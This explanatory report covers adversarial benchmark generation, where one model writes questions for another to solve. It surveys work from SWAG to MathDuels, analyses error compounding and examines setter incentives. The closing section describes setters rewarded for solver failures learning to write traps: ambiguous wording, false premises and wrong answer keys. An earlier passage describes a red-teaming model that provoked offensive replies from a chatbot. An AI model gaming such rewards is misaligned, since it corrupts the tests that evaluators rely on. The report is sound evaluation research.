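# Building AI benchmarks by having one model write questions that another must solve

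## What the method is and what came before it

A benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to compare AI models. For most of the field's history, people wrote the questions. In adversarial question generation, one language model writes questions to challenge a second model. The first model writes a question and a proposed answer. A judge, which may be a third model or an ordinary program, checks that the question makes sense and that the answer is right. The second model then tries the question without seeing the answer. If it fails, the question goes into the benchmark, or the first model scores a point. If it succeeds, the builders usually discard the question, or the second model scores the point.

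Suppose one model asks another how many different committees of three people can be chosen from five married couples if no husband and wife may serve together. The recorded answer is 80 (choose three of the five couples, then one person from each, which gives 10 × 8). A model that overlooks the restriction answers 120, and the question has exposed a real mistake. Now suppose the first model meant to include the restriction but left it out. The correct answer to the question as written is then 120, but the recorded answer is still 80, so competent models that answer 120 are marked wrong. Both cases are counted as failures in the same way, which causes most of the method's difficulties.

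Terminology varies between papers, so this report uses the following terms. The *setter* is the model that writes the question, also called the attacker, questioner, challenger, proposer or teacher. The *solver* is the model that answers it, also called the defender, answerer or student. The *judge* is the model or program that decides whether to admit a question and whether an answer is right. The *answer key* is the answer recorded as correct. A *sound question* has one determinable answer, gives enough information to reach it, and comes with a correct key. A *trap*, such as the committee question without its restriction, is a question that solvers fail because of a defect or an irrelevant obstacle rather than a lack of the ability being tested.

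A question's *solve rate* is the share of attempts that match the answer key, which can differ from the share that are correct. A *hit* is an admitted question that the solver answers wrongly. A setter's *rejection rate* is the share of its proposed questions that the judge refuses. A *failure filter* is a rule that keeps a question only if one or more solvers got it wrong.

### Why fixed tests run out

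In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those scores are near the highest observed. To measure how closely the top scores cluster, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio $R$, then compute an index, $\exp(-R^2)$. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher.

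That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large test sets don't dominate the results. This makes the noise look much larger than it would under ordinary sampling theory. For a test of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index is about 0.47, but with the full count of questions it would be practically zero. When they tried the full count, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ordering of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). Their evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore stronger than their evidence that nearly half are saturated.

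In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of them. Two months later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* then lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, by which time Google's and Anthropic's best models were above 97%. These scores depend on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 99.9% when the model's hidden reasoning is preserved between requests, but 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model carries forward only the notes it chose to write, so in September the test still left room for improvement in the standard setup.

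Scores can also rise through contamination, which occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training text, so that the score partly measures memory. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, increasingly tracked exposure to the code repositories behind the tasks. One remedy is to keep tests private. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to support a firm conclusion. Another remedy is to use new questions, which a model can write by the thousand. These cannot have leaked word for word, but if the model writing them was trained on the same web pages as the solver, it may well reproduce a familiar problem with the numbers changed.

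Writing benchmarks by hand also takes a lot of expert labour. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of graduate-level knowledge, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 338 mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Mathematicians wrote and vetted them, but an update in June 2026 still addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The problems also did not stay difficult for models for long. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier. An earlier Claude model had scored below 10% at the start of the year, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the revision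 fell in between.

Epoch AI's *AI in math* reproduces a May 2026 remark by Greg Burnham, of the same research group, that benchmark builders must give up at least one of text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading and the superiority of human experts. Letting models write the questions is a way to keep the first three, but a person or a system must then verify questions that people may no longer be able to check quickly.

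### Machine-written wrong answers

Models entered the process by way of multiple-choice options. When people write wrong answers they leave habits of style behind, and a model can learn to spot those without understanding the question. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such clues with a procedure they named adversarial filtering. They took pairs of consecutive video captions and asked which ending follows. The real caption supplied the right answer, and a language model wrote 1,023 wrong ones for each question. The filter then worked in rounds:

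1. Split the questions at random into two parts.
2. Train a group of classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the second part, replace wrong endings that the classifiers saw through with others that fooled them.
4. Split again and repeat, until the classifiers stop losing accuracy.

The classifiers were deliberately shallow, using features such as length and word choice. People supplied the right answers, a machine wrote and selected the wrong ones, and crowd workers checked what remained. People could answer 88% of the resulting questions, while models at the time scored below 60%.

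BERT, a stronger language model from Google, soon passed 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) examined why. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings without the context, and 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled, where guessing gives 25%. It had mostly learned to recognise the output of a weak text generator. HellaSwag therefore used a better generator and made BERT the filter. BERT's accuracy fell to 47.3%, compared with 95.6% for people.

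On the questions drawn from video captions, people scored only 60% after filtering. Selecting endings that fooled a strong classifier had produced flawed questions as well as hard ones, because some of those endings were perfectly reasonable answers. Crowd workers identified these endings over several rounds of checks, and replacing them raised human accuracy to 94%.

*QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020) had people write the questions and automated only the choice of wrong answers. Crowd workers wrote science questions that needed two separate facts. Each question had to lead at least one of two baseline systems to a wrong option, and workers earned a bonus for fooling both. A BERT model with further training and better retrieval of facts still scored 86.4%. Two models then picked harder wrong options from the correct answers to other questions, which lowered the score to 72.9%; randomly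 chosen options had barely lowered it. Three annotators checked each question in the evaluation sets for "wrong" options that were in fact right, and this check removed a fifth of those questions.

### People writing against a live model

Meanwhile, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had crowd workers try to fool a model directly. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each worker received a passage and one of these three labels and wrote a statement to fit the label. The model answered immediately, and the worker saw its probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new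 examples for the next round.

The bookkeeping from that project is still useful. Between the first round and the second, the average number of tries rose from 3.4 to 6.4, and the average time per confirmed success from 199 seconds to 355. Over all three rounds the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of the examples, but the checkers confirmed only 9.5%. About half of the apparent failures, then, did not survive a second look, and these were examples by people with a bonus riding on confirmation. (The first round's opponent also scored zero on that round's test, by construction, which is a bias of its own.)

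Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this arrangement into *Dynabench*, an open web platform with four initial tasks. They said they built it because models were saturating benchmarks quickly. GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, had been saturated in less than a year. On the platform, a model served as the opponent, and its answers showed immediately whether it had been fooled. People still wrote every example and verified the ones that fooled the model.

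In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) had trivia enthusiasts and college students write questions to stump question-answering models. Some writers ran out of ways to do this and resorted to vagueness. One wrote that many songs from 1987 contain a line that rhymes with "ketchup". Experienced trivia writers produced acceptable questions 57% of the time, and the students 38%. Of the 184 questions used in the competition, 73 stumped every human team and every machine. Some of those may have been fair but hard, since writers and answerers know different things, but human writers are evidently tempted to write traps too.

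### Replacing the adversary, then the examiner

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to provoke offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot, because human annotation was expensive and limited the number and variety of attacks. The model wrote half a million conversation-opening questions, and a classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies, or 18,444, as offensive. People wrote the short prompts that steered the attacking model, and the classifier was trained on a dataset of human attempts to provoke chatbots. This is an easier problem than writing an exam because the questions didn't need an answer key.

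They also trained the attacking model by rewarding it when the chatbot replied offensively. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible". These were mostly variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, so they exposed the same real weakness repeatedly.

A year later, in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas and then grade other models' answers without any reference text. They gave it both jobs because, when it graded answers to somebody else's questions, 18 of 100 verdicts were wrong, and they supposed that it would do better on topics it had chosen. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of the 10,000 questions and found no errors, though a sample of that size is still compatible with an error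 rate of up to about 3%. People's other tasks were to pick the list of subjects, write the prompts and compare a sample of the grades with their own.

GPT-4 was not rewarded for writing questions that other models would fail, and the questions were easy. ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of them, and Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, on 96.5%. By the standards used earlier in this history, the test was already saturated when it was released, at least for chat models. The method this report covers combines the two precedents, an examiner that supplies the answer key and an adversary that is rewarded when the solver answers incorrectly.

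### Test sets, tournaments and training data

Builders use the same loop in three ways, and a bad question does different damage in each. The first is to make a fixed question set. The loop runs once, and the surviving questions become a benchmark. Models that played no part in making it take the test later, so a bad question that survives counts against all of them. *BenchBench* (2026) has models design such sets and measures how much their adversarial questions lower the accuracy of strong solvers. The drop is most informative when the questions remain valid and still separate better models from worse ones.

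In a continuing tournament, every participant writes questions for the others and answers theirs, and newcomers bring new questions. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a tournament of this kind, based on a mathematicians' duel of 1535. Such a tournament produces a ranking. A trap question moves points from the solvers to its author, which gives the author a reason to write another.

The loop can also make training data. *Ask-E* (2026) describes frameworks in which a single model writes questions and learns from its attempts to answer them. Nobody publishes a score from the individual questions, so a flawed one mostly wastes training effort or teaches the model something false. Some projects produce both test and training data. Nie and colleagues kept confirmed failures for their test sets and used other examples, including ones the model got right, for training.

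The following sections cover fixed question sets and tournaments. They also use evidence from training loops, because a setter rewarded over many rounds of training has time to develop bad habits that a single run might not reveal. Findings from these loops are labeled as training studies.

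## Writing multi-step questions with a setter, a solver and a judge

Anantha, Hor and colleagues (2025) describe a loop with all three roles in *NanoFlux*. They built it at Amazon to produce training data, but they document the question writing closely, including the prompts and thresholds. They started from existing questions in three subjects. The arithmetic questions came from GSMHard, a set of grade-school word problems with enlarged numbers. The genomics questions came from GenomeBench, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from expert discussions of gene editing, and the medical questions came from MultiMedQA, a collection of exam and health questions.

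### From seed questions to a stored question

In each round, a program randomly draws five to seven seed questions for arithmetic or genomics, or seven to twelve for medicine. The setter identifies the main concept in each question, looks for connections between the concepts, and writes one new question that requires several of them at once, along with a worked solution and an answer. Anantha and colleagues call this "concept stitching".

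Two seeds are enough to see how it works. Suppose the first asks how long an empty 600-litre tank takes to fill at 12 litres a minute (50 minutes). The second concerns a barrel with room for 360 litres, a hose that adds 12 litres a minute and a leak that loses 3. The barrel gains 9 litres a minute, so it is full after 40. A setter could stitch them like this:

> An empty 600-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute. After 20 minutes, a leak starts draining 3 litres a minute while the filling continues. How many minutes after the start is the tank full?

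In the first 20 minutes the tank takes in 240 litres, which leaves 360 to fill. It then gains 9 litres a minute and takes another 40 minutes to fill, so the answer is 60 minutes. The first seed supplied the tank and the second supplied the leak. The 20-minute delay, which is in neither seed, connects them. The question no longer states the 360 litres, so a solver has to work it out before doing the second seed's calculation.

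The likely mistakes also lead to different wrong answers. A solver that leaves out the leak gets 50, one that starts the leak at the beginning gets 66⅔, and one that leaves out the first 20 minutes gets 40. The question needs both "empty" and "while the filling continues", because if either were missing it would have more than one reasonable answer.

Anantha and colleagues tell the setter in their published prompt that its sole objective is to write a question that will defeat the most advanced AI systems. They suggest combining elements of several seeds, adding "misdirection or subtle traps", making the intuitive approach fail, and requiring many steps in a row without a mistake. They leave it to the judge, not the setter, to ensure that the question is clear and solvable.

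Before the judge sees a question, a program checks that it is new. The program converts the text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compares it with the embedding of every earlier question. It rejects the question if any similarity is above 0.85, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. (In their appendix, Anantha and colleagues give 0.85 for arithmetic only, with stricter limits of 0.80 for genomics and 0.75 for medicine.) This check measures resemblance in subject and wording, so a question about a bank account losing money could pass even if it needed the same calculation as the tank question.

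The judge is o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It checks that the question is clear and gives enough information, that the setter's solution is correct, and that the final answer follows from the steps. For calculations it writes and runs a Python program, and for factual claims it searches Google and reads the top five results. If the question fails, the setter must write another. Anantha and colleagues report that running code cut the judge's errors in grading the setters' solutions by 27%.

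The errors this code can catch depend on how the judge writes it. Anantha and colleagues have the judge define the variables and then repeat the setter's steps. For the tank, the code would compute 12 × 20, then 600 − 240, then 360 ÷ 9, which would expose an arithmetic mistake. But if the setter had misread its own question and treated the tank as leaking from the start, code that copied its steps would confirm the wrong answer of 66⅔. A program written from the question alone, adding and removing water minute by minute, would return 60 and expose the error.

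The solver then tries the question without seeing the setter's solution. It has up to 500 tokens (pieces of words) to analyse the problem, 1,500 to solve it and 100 for the answer. Anantha and colleagues argue that tight limits make the difference between good and bad reasoning clearer, which may well help in training. In a test, the limits could also cause a solver to fail a long question because it ran out of tokens.

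In strict mode, the judge accepts the solver's attempt only if the reasoning is valid and the numerical answer is within one millionth of the key. In soft mode, it allows a small calculation error if the approach is sound. The judge also rates its confidence between 0 and 1. If the rating is below 0.9, it marks the attempt again under a prompt that explicitly requests higher confidence. After three low ratings, the program discards the question. The retry is an odd design, since a model can comply by reporting a higher number without a better reason for its verdict.

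Anantha and colleagues have the two models swap roles after each turn so that one model's weaknesses don't shape the whole set. For arithmetic and genomics, the models are Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and Anthropic's far larger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For medicine, a medical version of Gemma replaces Gemma-3-4B. Because the two models differ so much in ability, the resulting set mixes two very different standards of difficulty. Gemma scored only 48.1% on the arithmetic benchmark before training, so it could fail a fairly ordinary question, whereas a question that Gemma wrote and Claude failed might well be faulty.

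A question enters the final set if the solver fails it, or if the solver is right but its reasoning has a similarity below 0.75 to the setter's. On the tank question, a solver might notice that the tank would have lost an extra 60 litres if it had leaked from the start, and compute (600 − 60) ÷ 9 = 60. The program could keep the question because this reasoning differs from the setter's, even though the answer is correct. Generation stops at 200 stored questions or 1,000 turns, whichever comes first.

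### What the fine-tuning gains measure

Anantha and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on each set of 200, that is, they continued its training on just those examples. They compared the results with fine-tuning on the benchmark's full training data.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After the full training data | After 200 NanoFlux questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard (arithmetic) | 48.1% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
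| GenomeBench (genomics) | 52.8% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| MultiMedQA (medicine) | 35.6% | 44.7% | 61.2% |

They report gains over the full data of 5.9, 3.6 and 16.6 percentage points, though the rounded scores in the table give 3.7 and 16.5 for the last two. So a small model learned more from a small set of generated questions with worked solutions than from a much larger ordinary set.

This is weak evidence that the same questions would make a good test. Wrong answer keys do less damage in training than in a test, and Anantha and colleagues cite work in which models learned mainly from the structure of worked solutions, even when some final answers were wrong. They also did not give the 200 questions to a range of other models to see whether stronger ones scored higher, and they leave a systematic comparison of the judge with human experts to future work.

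It isn't clear that the gains come from the method's adversarial part either. Follow-up experiments varied the number of examples, the number of seeds and the quality of the reasoning, but none tested 200 questions from the same setters chosen regardless of whether the solver failed. Claude wrote on alternate turns, so some of the improvement may come from learning from a larger model's solutions. The seeds also came from the benchmarks used for the final scores, which may have made the benchmarks' style familiar.

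The medical result is noisy too. The main comparison gives 61.2% after 200 questions, while the experiment that varies the number of examples gives 66.4%, also after 200 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.1% to 71.7%. The two figures are compatible, but they differ by 5.2 points, which is more than the gain in genomics.

The experiment with seeds is probably the most useful one for anyone writing a test. More seeds produced more intricate questions, which were often worse to learn from. Accuracy in arithmetic fell from 63.8% with six seeds to 59.5% with ten, and in genomics from 64.6% with five to 53.9% with ten. Accuracy in medicine peaked at 71.1% with nine seeds and fell to 68.9% with twelve. The more intricate questions may have been too hard for a small model to learn from, or they may have been faulty more often. Anantha and colleagues did not count faults at each number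 of seeds, so either explanation could be right.

Their sample genomics question gives some reason to suspect faults. It combines the design of a gene-editing guide, an unintended mutation, the stability of an RNA molecule and oxidative stress in *E. coli* bacteria, then asks which of five plans would "most effectively" help. One plan depends on RNA interference, a mechanism that *E. coli* lacks, so a knowledgeable solver can rule it out. Choosing among the other four depends largely on priorities. The scenario also has a researcher trying to alter an enzyme's catalysis with a synonymous mutation, which is strange because such mutations leave the enzyme's sequence unchanged. The question's seeds are connected by a shared topic, rather than by a number that leads to the answer as in the tank question, and there may be no single answer to record.

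### Building the problem outwards from its answer

NanoFlux's setter writes a complete hard question and its solution in one go. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) object to this approach in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, arguing that if a model writes a problem and then solves it, the problem is by definition one that the model can solve. Their framework, CHASE, starts from an easy problem with a known answer and builds a difficult context around it.

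In the arithmetic version, the setter starts with an existing word problem whose answer is, for example, that Jack has 4 pens. It then adds that Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now, and asks how many Jill has. The new answer is 12. The combined text never states Jack's total, so the solver has to find it first. The setter then builds the next problem on the 12, again without stating it, and repeats this to link up to eight problems.

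Two other models check each link by solving the short new problem. If either model's answer differs from the setter's, the program discards the link and tries again from the previous version. Each check therefore stays about as easy as the original word problem, however long the chain becomes. The 500 finished problems averaged 3.5 links and about 255 words.

Patel and colleagues also applied the idea to documents and code. For document questions, the setter first writes the question and a multi-part answer. It then writes documents that each contain part of the answer, along with others that answer similar but different questions. On average, a question has 3.3 relevant documents and 7.7 irrelevant ones. In the coding version, the setter writes a function that uses at least four of ten smaller functions. The program then scatters the smaller functions it used across ten files, among 100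 irrelevant functions. The solver has to find the right ones and write the missing function.

The best of 15 models scored 63.2% on the document questions, 38.2% on code and 65.4% on arithmetic. These 2024 models were far weaker than today's, but several scored above 90% on GSM8K, the standard test of grade-school arithmetic that supplied many of the starting problems. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote CHASE's arithmetic problems, scored 94.2% on GSM8K and 48.4% on the problems it wrote. This gap overstates how much harder the new problems are, because Patel and colleagues had thrown out roughly three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve.

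In a fairer comparison, with direct prompting, building problems in small steps made them harder and less error-prone. Patel and colleagues asked a model to make existing problems more complex in the usual way and discarded easy ones in the same proportion as for CHASE. Three leading models scored 82.5% to 88.9% on these arithmetic problems and 59.8% to 65.4% on CHASE's. The researchers read 100 of the directly prompted problems and found that 34 were ambiguous or had faulty reasoning or answers. Similar checks of 100 questions from each CHASE set found 7 errors in arithmetic, 6 in document questions and 3 in code.

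It may not have made them harder for good reasons, however. In one of their sample problems, Harry sleeps nine hours and James six, and then both jog for four times the difference. They divide those 12 hours into sessions, lengthen the sessions, double their number, and add one rest session "for every 1/3 of the number of jogging sessions in their regimen". The hidden quantities are 3, 12, 4, 3, 6, 2 and 8, and the arithmetic is easy. Gemini 1.5 Pro went wrong only at the last step, which is also the most awkwardly worded.

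Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some problems use unnatural language that may be ambiguous. They also prompted solvers to work through one sentence at a time, which raised scores only a little, from 65.4% to 69.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 59.8% to 61.4% for GPT-4o.

### Letting the setter plan its own attack

Xu and colleagues went the other way in MathDuels and gave their setters very little guidance. Each model receives a field of mathematics and the information that it is in a competition. It then works in three stages:

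1. It writes a prompt for creating a hard problem in that field.
2. It follows its own prompt and produces a problem with a single mathematical expression as the answer.
3. It rewrites the problem as a variant that needs deeper reasoning, once or several times.

The first stage is meant to make the model think about what makes a problem hard before it writes one. Each run of this stage produces a different prompt, which also makes the problems more varied. In the third stage, the setter might replace "after 20 minutes" in the tank question with "when the tank is two-fifths full". The answer remains 60, but the solver must now work out when the leak begins.

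To measure what each stage contributes, Xu and colleagues ran their four strongest setters with one, two and all three stages and recorded 432 attempts at the problems from each version. Solvers failed 22 attempts (5.1%) when the setters were asked directly for a problem, 41 (9.5%) when the setters used a prompt they had written themselves, and 108 (25.0%) when the rewriting stage was added. Rewriting therefore increased failures the most. The results also show that a model can write problems from the top down that models of similar strength often fail, which weakens Patel and colleagues' argument against that approach.

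Some of the increase could have come from invalid problems, since the results of the ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system one at a time) give only the total number of errors at each stage. But in the main tournament, where all setters used the full process, the verifying model excluded 11 of 570 problems as invalid, so invalid problems probably did not cause most of the rise from 5% to 25%.

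Giving the solvers a tool for running code lowered the three error rates to 3.0%, 6.9% and 21.1%. Most of the remaining difficulty therefore did not come from arithmetic.

The last row of the table, for setters that could also run code, lists 84 errors out of 432 and an error rate of 21.8%, but 84 out of 432 is 19.4%. A rate of 21.8% would need 94 errors, or 84 errors in about 385 attempts. The later version of the paper, which Xu and colleagues retitled *A Self-Play Benchmark That Grows*, repeats both figures. Their conclusion that code made little difference to the setters holds at either rate, because both are close to the 21.1% in the row above.

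Hard problems are still difficult to write on demand. Even with all three stages, 39% of the valid problems in the tournament were solved by every model that tried them.

### How small error rates compound

The simplest way to make a question harder is to add steps. If a solver gets each step right with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, it gets all $n$ steps right with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, it completes 10 steps 60% of the time but 20 steps only 36% of the time, so it usually fails the 20-step question even though it is good at each step.

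Long questions also magnify differences between solvers. On a single step, solvers with 95% and 99% accuracy are hard to tell apart. Over 20 steps they succeed 36% and 82% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns the calculation round and asks how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. With a required success rate of one half, the limit is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p},$$

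which is about 13 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small improvements that barely register on short questions can therefore make a large practical difference on long ones. This is the best argument for including long chains in a test, since a lot of useful work consists of many easy steps.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that their accuracy changes over the course of a long task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) reports that accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences even when each step is simple, and attributes failures more to execution than to planning. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results from having models carry out MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier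 ones.

A solver with 95% accuracy per step would complete a 196-step chain about once in 23,000 attempts. To succeed half the time, it would need more than 99.6% accuracy per step. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* presents its result as evidence against such pessimism, but its system made the arithmetic reliable by sampling repeated answers to each basic operation. A solver limited to one attempt and 1,500 tokens can't do this, so a chain that is easy for that system can be very hard for this solver.

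Errors compound in the answer key too. A setter that works through 20 steps at 95% accuracy per step will record a wrong answer 64% of the time. A judge that rereads the whole solution has to follow the same long chain, so it matters that CHASE checks each link separately. About 7 in 100 of its problems are wrong, with an average of 3.5 links per problem, which is an error rate of about 2% per link if the errors are spread evenly. At that rate, a chain of eight links would still be faulty 15% of the time.

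A long chain of steps may also be a poor test of how well the solver knows the subject. Twenty steps of addition mostly test whether a solver can keep track of the steps, and a setter rewarded when the solver fails can always add more.

### Difficulty hidden in a short question

Xu and colleagues compare two problems that GPT-5.2 wrote for the tournament. One is to count the ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided polygon red, blue and green, treating rotations and reflections as the same. There must be four corners of each colour, and no two neighbours may match. Going round in one direction, each of the six possible changes of colour (red to blue, blue to red and so on) must happen exactly twice. Only 11 of 19 models got it right.

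The difficulty lies in finding a useful way to picture it. Draw three dots, one for each colour, and two arrows in each direction between every pair, which makes 12 arrows. A walk round the polygon is then a closed tour of the dots that uses each arrow once, and a standard theorem about such tours gives 486 colourings for a polygon in a fixed position. (The condition about four corners of each colour turns out to be redundant.)

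A polygon with 12 sides has 24 rotations and reflections, but dividing 486 by 24 gives 20.25, so some colourings must themselves be symmetrical. A half-turn leaves 18 of them unchanged, and each of the six reflections through opposite corners leaves 24 unchanged. The identity leaves all 486, and the other symmetries leave none. The number of distinct colourings is the average over all 24 symmetries:

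$$\frac{486 + 18 + 6 \times 24}{24} = 27.$$

Once a solver has the picture, there are only a few steps. Without it, there is no obvious place to begin.

The other problem, in topology, looks much harder, but 17 of 19 models solved it. It starts with four spheres joined at a point and a three-dimensional cell attached along a specified combination of them. A map from this space to itself is used to build another space, called a mapping torus. The solver must find the mapping torus's second homotopy group, which records the different ways a sphere can wrap around inside it.

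A solver that knows the theory can identify the method from the specialist vocabulary and ignore most of the statement. Building the torus adds a loop, which does not affect this group, so the details of the map are irrelevant. The four spheres contribute four independent integers, and the attached cell makes twice the sum of two of the spheres equal to zero. The answer is $\mathbb{Z}^3 \oplus \mathbb{Z}/2$, which means three independent integers and one component with two possible values.

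(Xu and colleagues give both success rates out of 19, although setters don't attempt their own problems and only 18 other models took part. The exact shares may be slightly different, but not by enough to change the comparison.)

Two problems can only illustrate this explanation, but the averages across fields also fit it. Models scored 82.5% on discrete mathematics, which includes counting problems like the polygon, and 92.2% on probability and statistics, where many problems followed familiar templates. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of problem that models tend to write in each field, and don't treat it as a ranking of the fields by difficulty.

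They see the same difference between strong and weak setters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest setter, asked for the number of groups of order 2,024 in which every element of odd order belongs to the commutator subgroup (a part of the group that measures how far the group is from being commutative). The condition rules out whole families of groups, but a solver has to work out which ones before it can count the remaining 15. Eight of 19 models solved it. Grok 4.20, a weaker setter, wrote an algebra problem that every model solved by applying a textbook formula.

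A setter can also hide a structure in a question and then get the answer wrong itself. Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Ruling out differences of 10 and 11 effectively arranges the numbers in a circle, with 12 next to 1. Kimi recorded the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 of the 19 models found.

### How much length explains

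*Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) measured the link between length and failure on 607 mathematics problems. Experts, including International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, wrote the problems to defeat AI models, and the builders rejected or revised those that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 could solve. Five other models then tried each problem five times. GPT-5 failed 42% of its attempts, and the other four models each failed between 68% and 86%.

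Models failed more often on longer problems, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation with failure was 0.28 for the number of words in the question and 0.32 for the number of words in the written solution, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the five solvers, a question twice as long had a failure rate about eight percentage points higher. The effect was similar for every solver.

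Cabrera and colleagues describe these as associations, not causes. A question may be long because the mathematics is complicated, and solvers may fail it for that reason rather than because of the extra words. Solution length is an even less direct measure, since solvers never see the solution and another author might have found a shorter one. All the problems had also passed a filter designed to remove easy ones, so the correlations could be different in an ordinary collection. They give reason to suspect that length could partly explain a difference between two test scores, but they don't support a rule that longer questions are better or worse.

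Their sample problem is short, but it is hard because a general argument misses one case. The solver must find the sum of the whole numbers $m$ from 1 to 30 for which there is no rectangle with whole-number sides $u$ and $v$ and area $m^{19}$ such that $v - 3u$ is a multiple of 14. A general argument about remainders on division by 7 rules out such a rectangle for 14 values of $m$. It misses $m = 13$, for which there is also no such rectangle, because every divisor of $13^{19}$ leaves a remainder of 1 or 6 on division by 7 and the rectangle would need a side that leaves 2 or 5. A solver that stops at the general argument answers 213 instead of 226.

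Length may even make a question slightly less useful for comparing models. After adjusting for difficulty, Cabrera and colleagues found that the five solvers disagreed somewhat less on longer questions (a correlation of −0.21), though they treat this result as exploratory. They suggest reporting scores separately for short and long questions, which would at least show whether a model's lead depends on question length.

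## Why a setter paid for wrong answers writes traps

The simplest way to reward a setter is by the share of answers that are wrong, so a question with solve rate $s$ earns $1 - s$. A sound question that solvers get right 70% of the time earns 0.3. A question that nobody can answer earns the maximum of 1, and so does an easy question with the wrong answer in its key. If a setter has ten sound questions at 70%, replacing one with an unanswerable question raises its total reward from 3 to 3.7.

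The setter doesn't need to intend any of this. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned more than usual. If a slip in the wording makes every solver fail, the slip earns the top reward and the algorithm reinforces it. Benchmark builders usually leave the setter's weights alone, but they may tell it to write questions that models fail, show it a running score, or keep only the questions that solvers got wrong. All of these favour traps to some extent. (Human question writers respond to the same payoff, as the vague trivia questions in the first section suggest.)

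### Kinds of trap

In the tank question from the previous section, an empty 600-litre tank fills at 12 litres a minute, a leak of 3 litres a minute starts after 20 minutes, and the tank is full 60 minutes after filling starts. Small changes turn the question into several kinds of trap.

Suppose the problem says instead that the leaking tank "loses 1% a minute", which could mean 1% of its capacity or 1% of its contents. If it means capacity, the leak takes 6 litres a minute, the remaining 360 litres collect at 6 litres a minute, and the tank is full after 80 minutes. If it means contents, the leak starts at 2.4 litres a minute and grows as the water rises. The volume $V$ then follows $dV/dt = 12 - 0.01V$ from 240 litres and reaches 600 after another $100 \ln 1.6 \approx 47$ minutes, so the tank is full after about 67. Both readings are reasonable, and the setter can earn more by recording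 whichever answer fewer solvers give.

A question can also rest on a false premise. With a leak of 15 litres a minute, the tank loses water from the twentieth minute on and never fills. A setter that overlooks this might divide the missing 360 litres by the difference of 3 litres a minute, add the first 20 minutes, and record 140 minutes as the answer. Solvers that correctly answer "never" would be marked wrong.

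A missing rule is often harder to spot than a missing number. A programming question may ask for the shortest route between two towns when two routes tie, without a rule for choosing between them. If the answer key contains only one route, a program that returns the other is marked wrong. An unstated convention can cause a similar problem. The remainder when −7 is divided by 3 is 2 in Python and −1 in C, so a question about a program's output needs to name the language. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a tournament in which models question each other, the judges rejected some questions of this kind.

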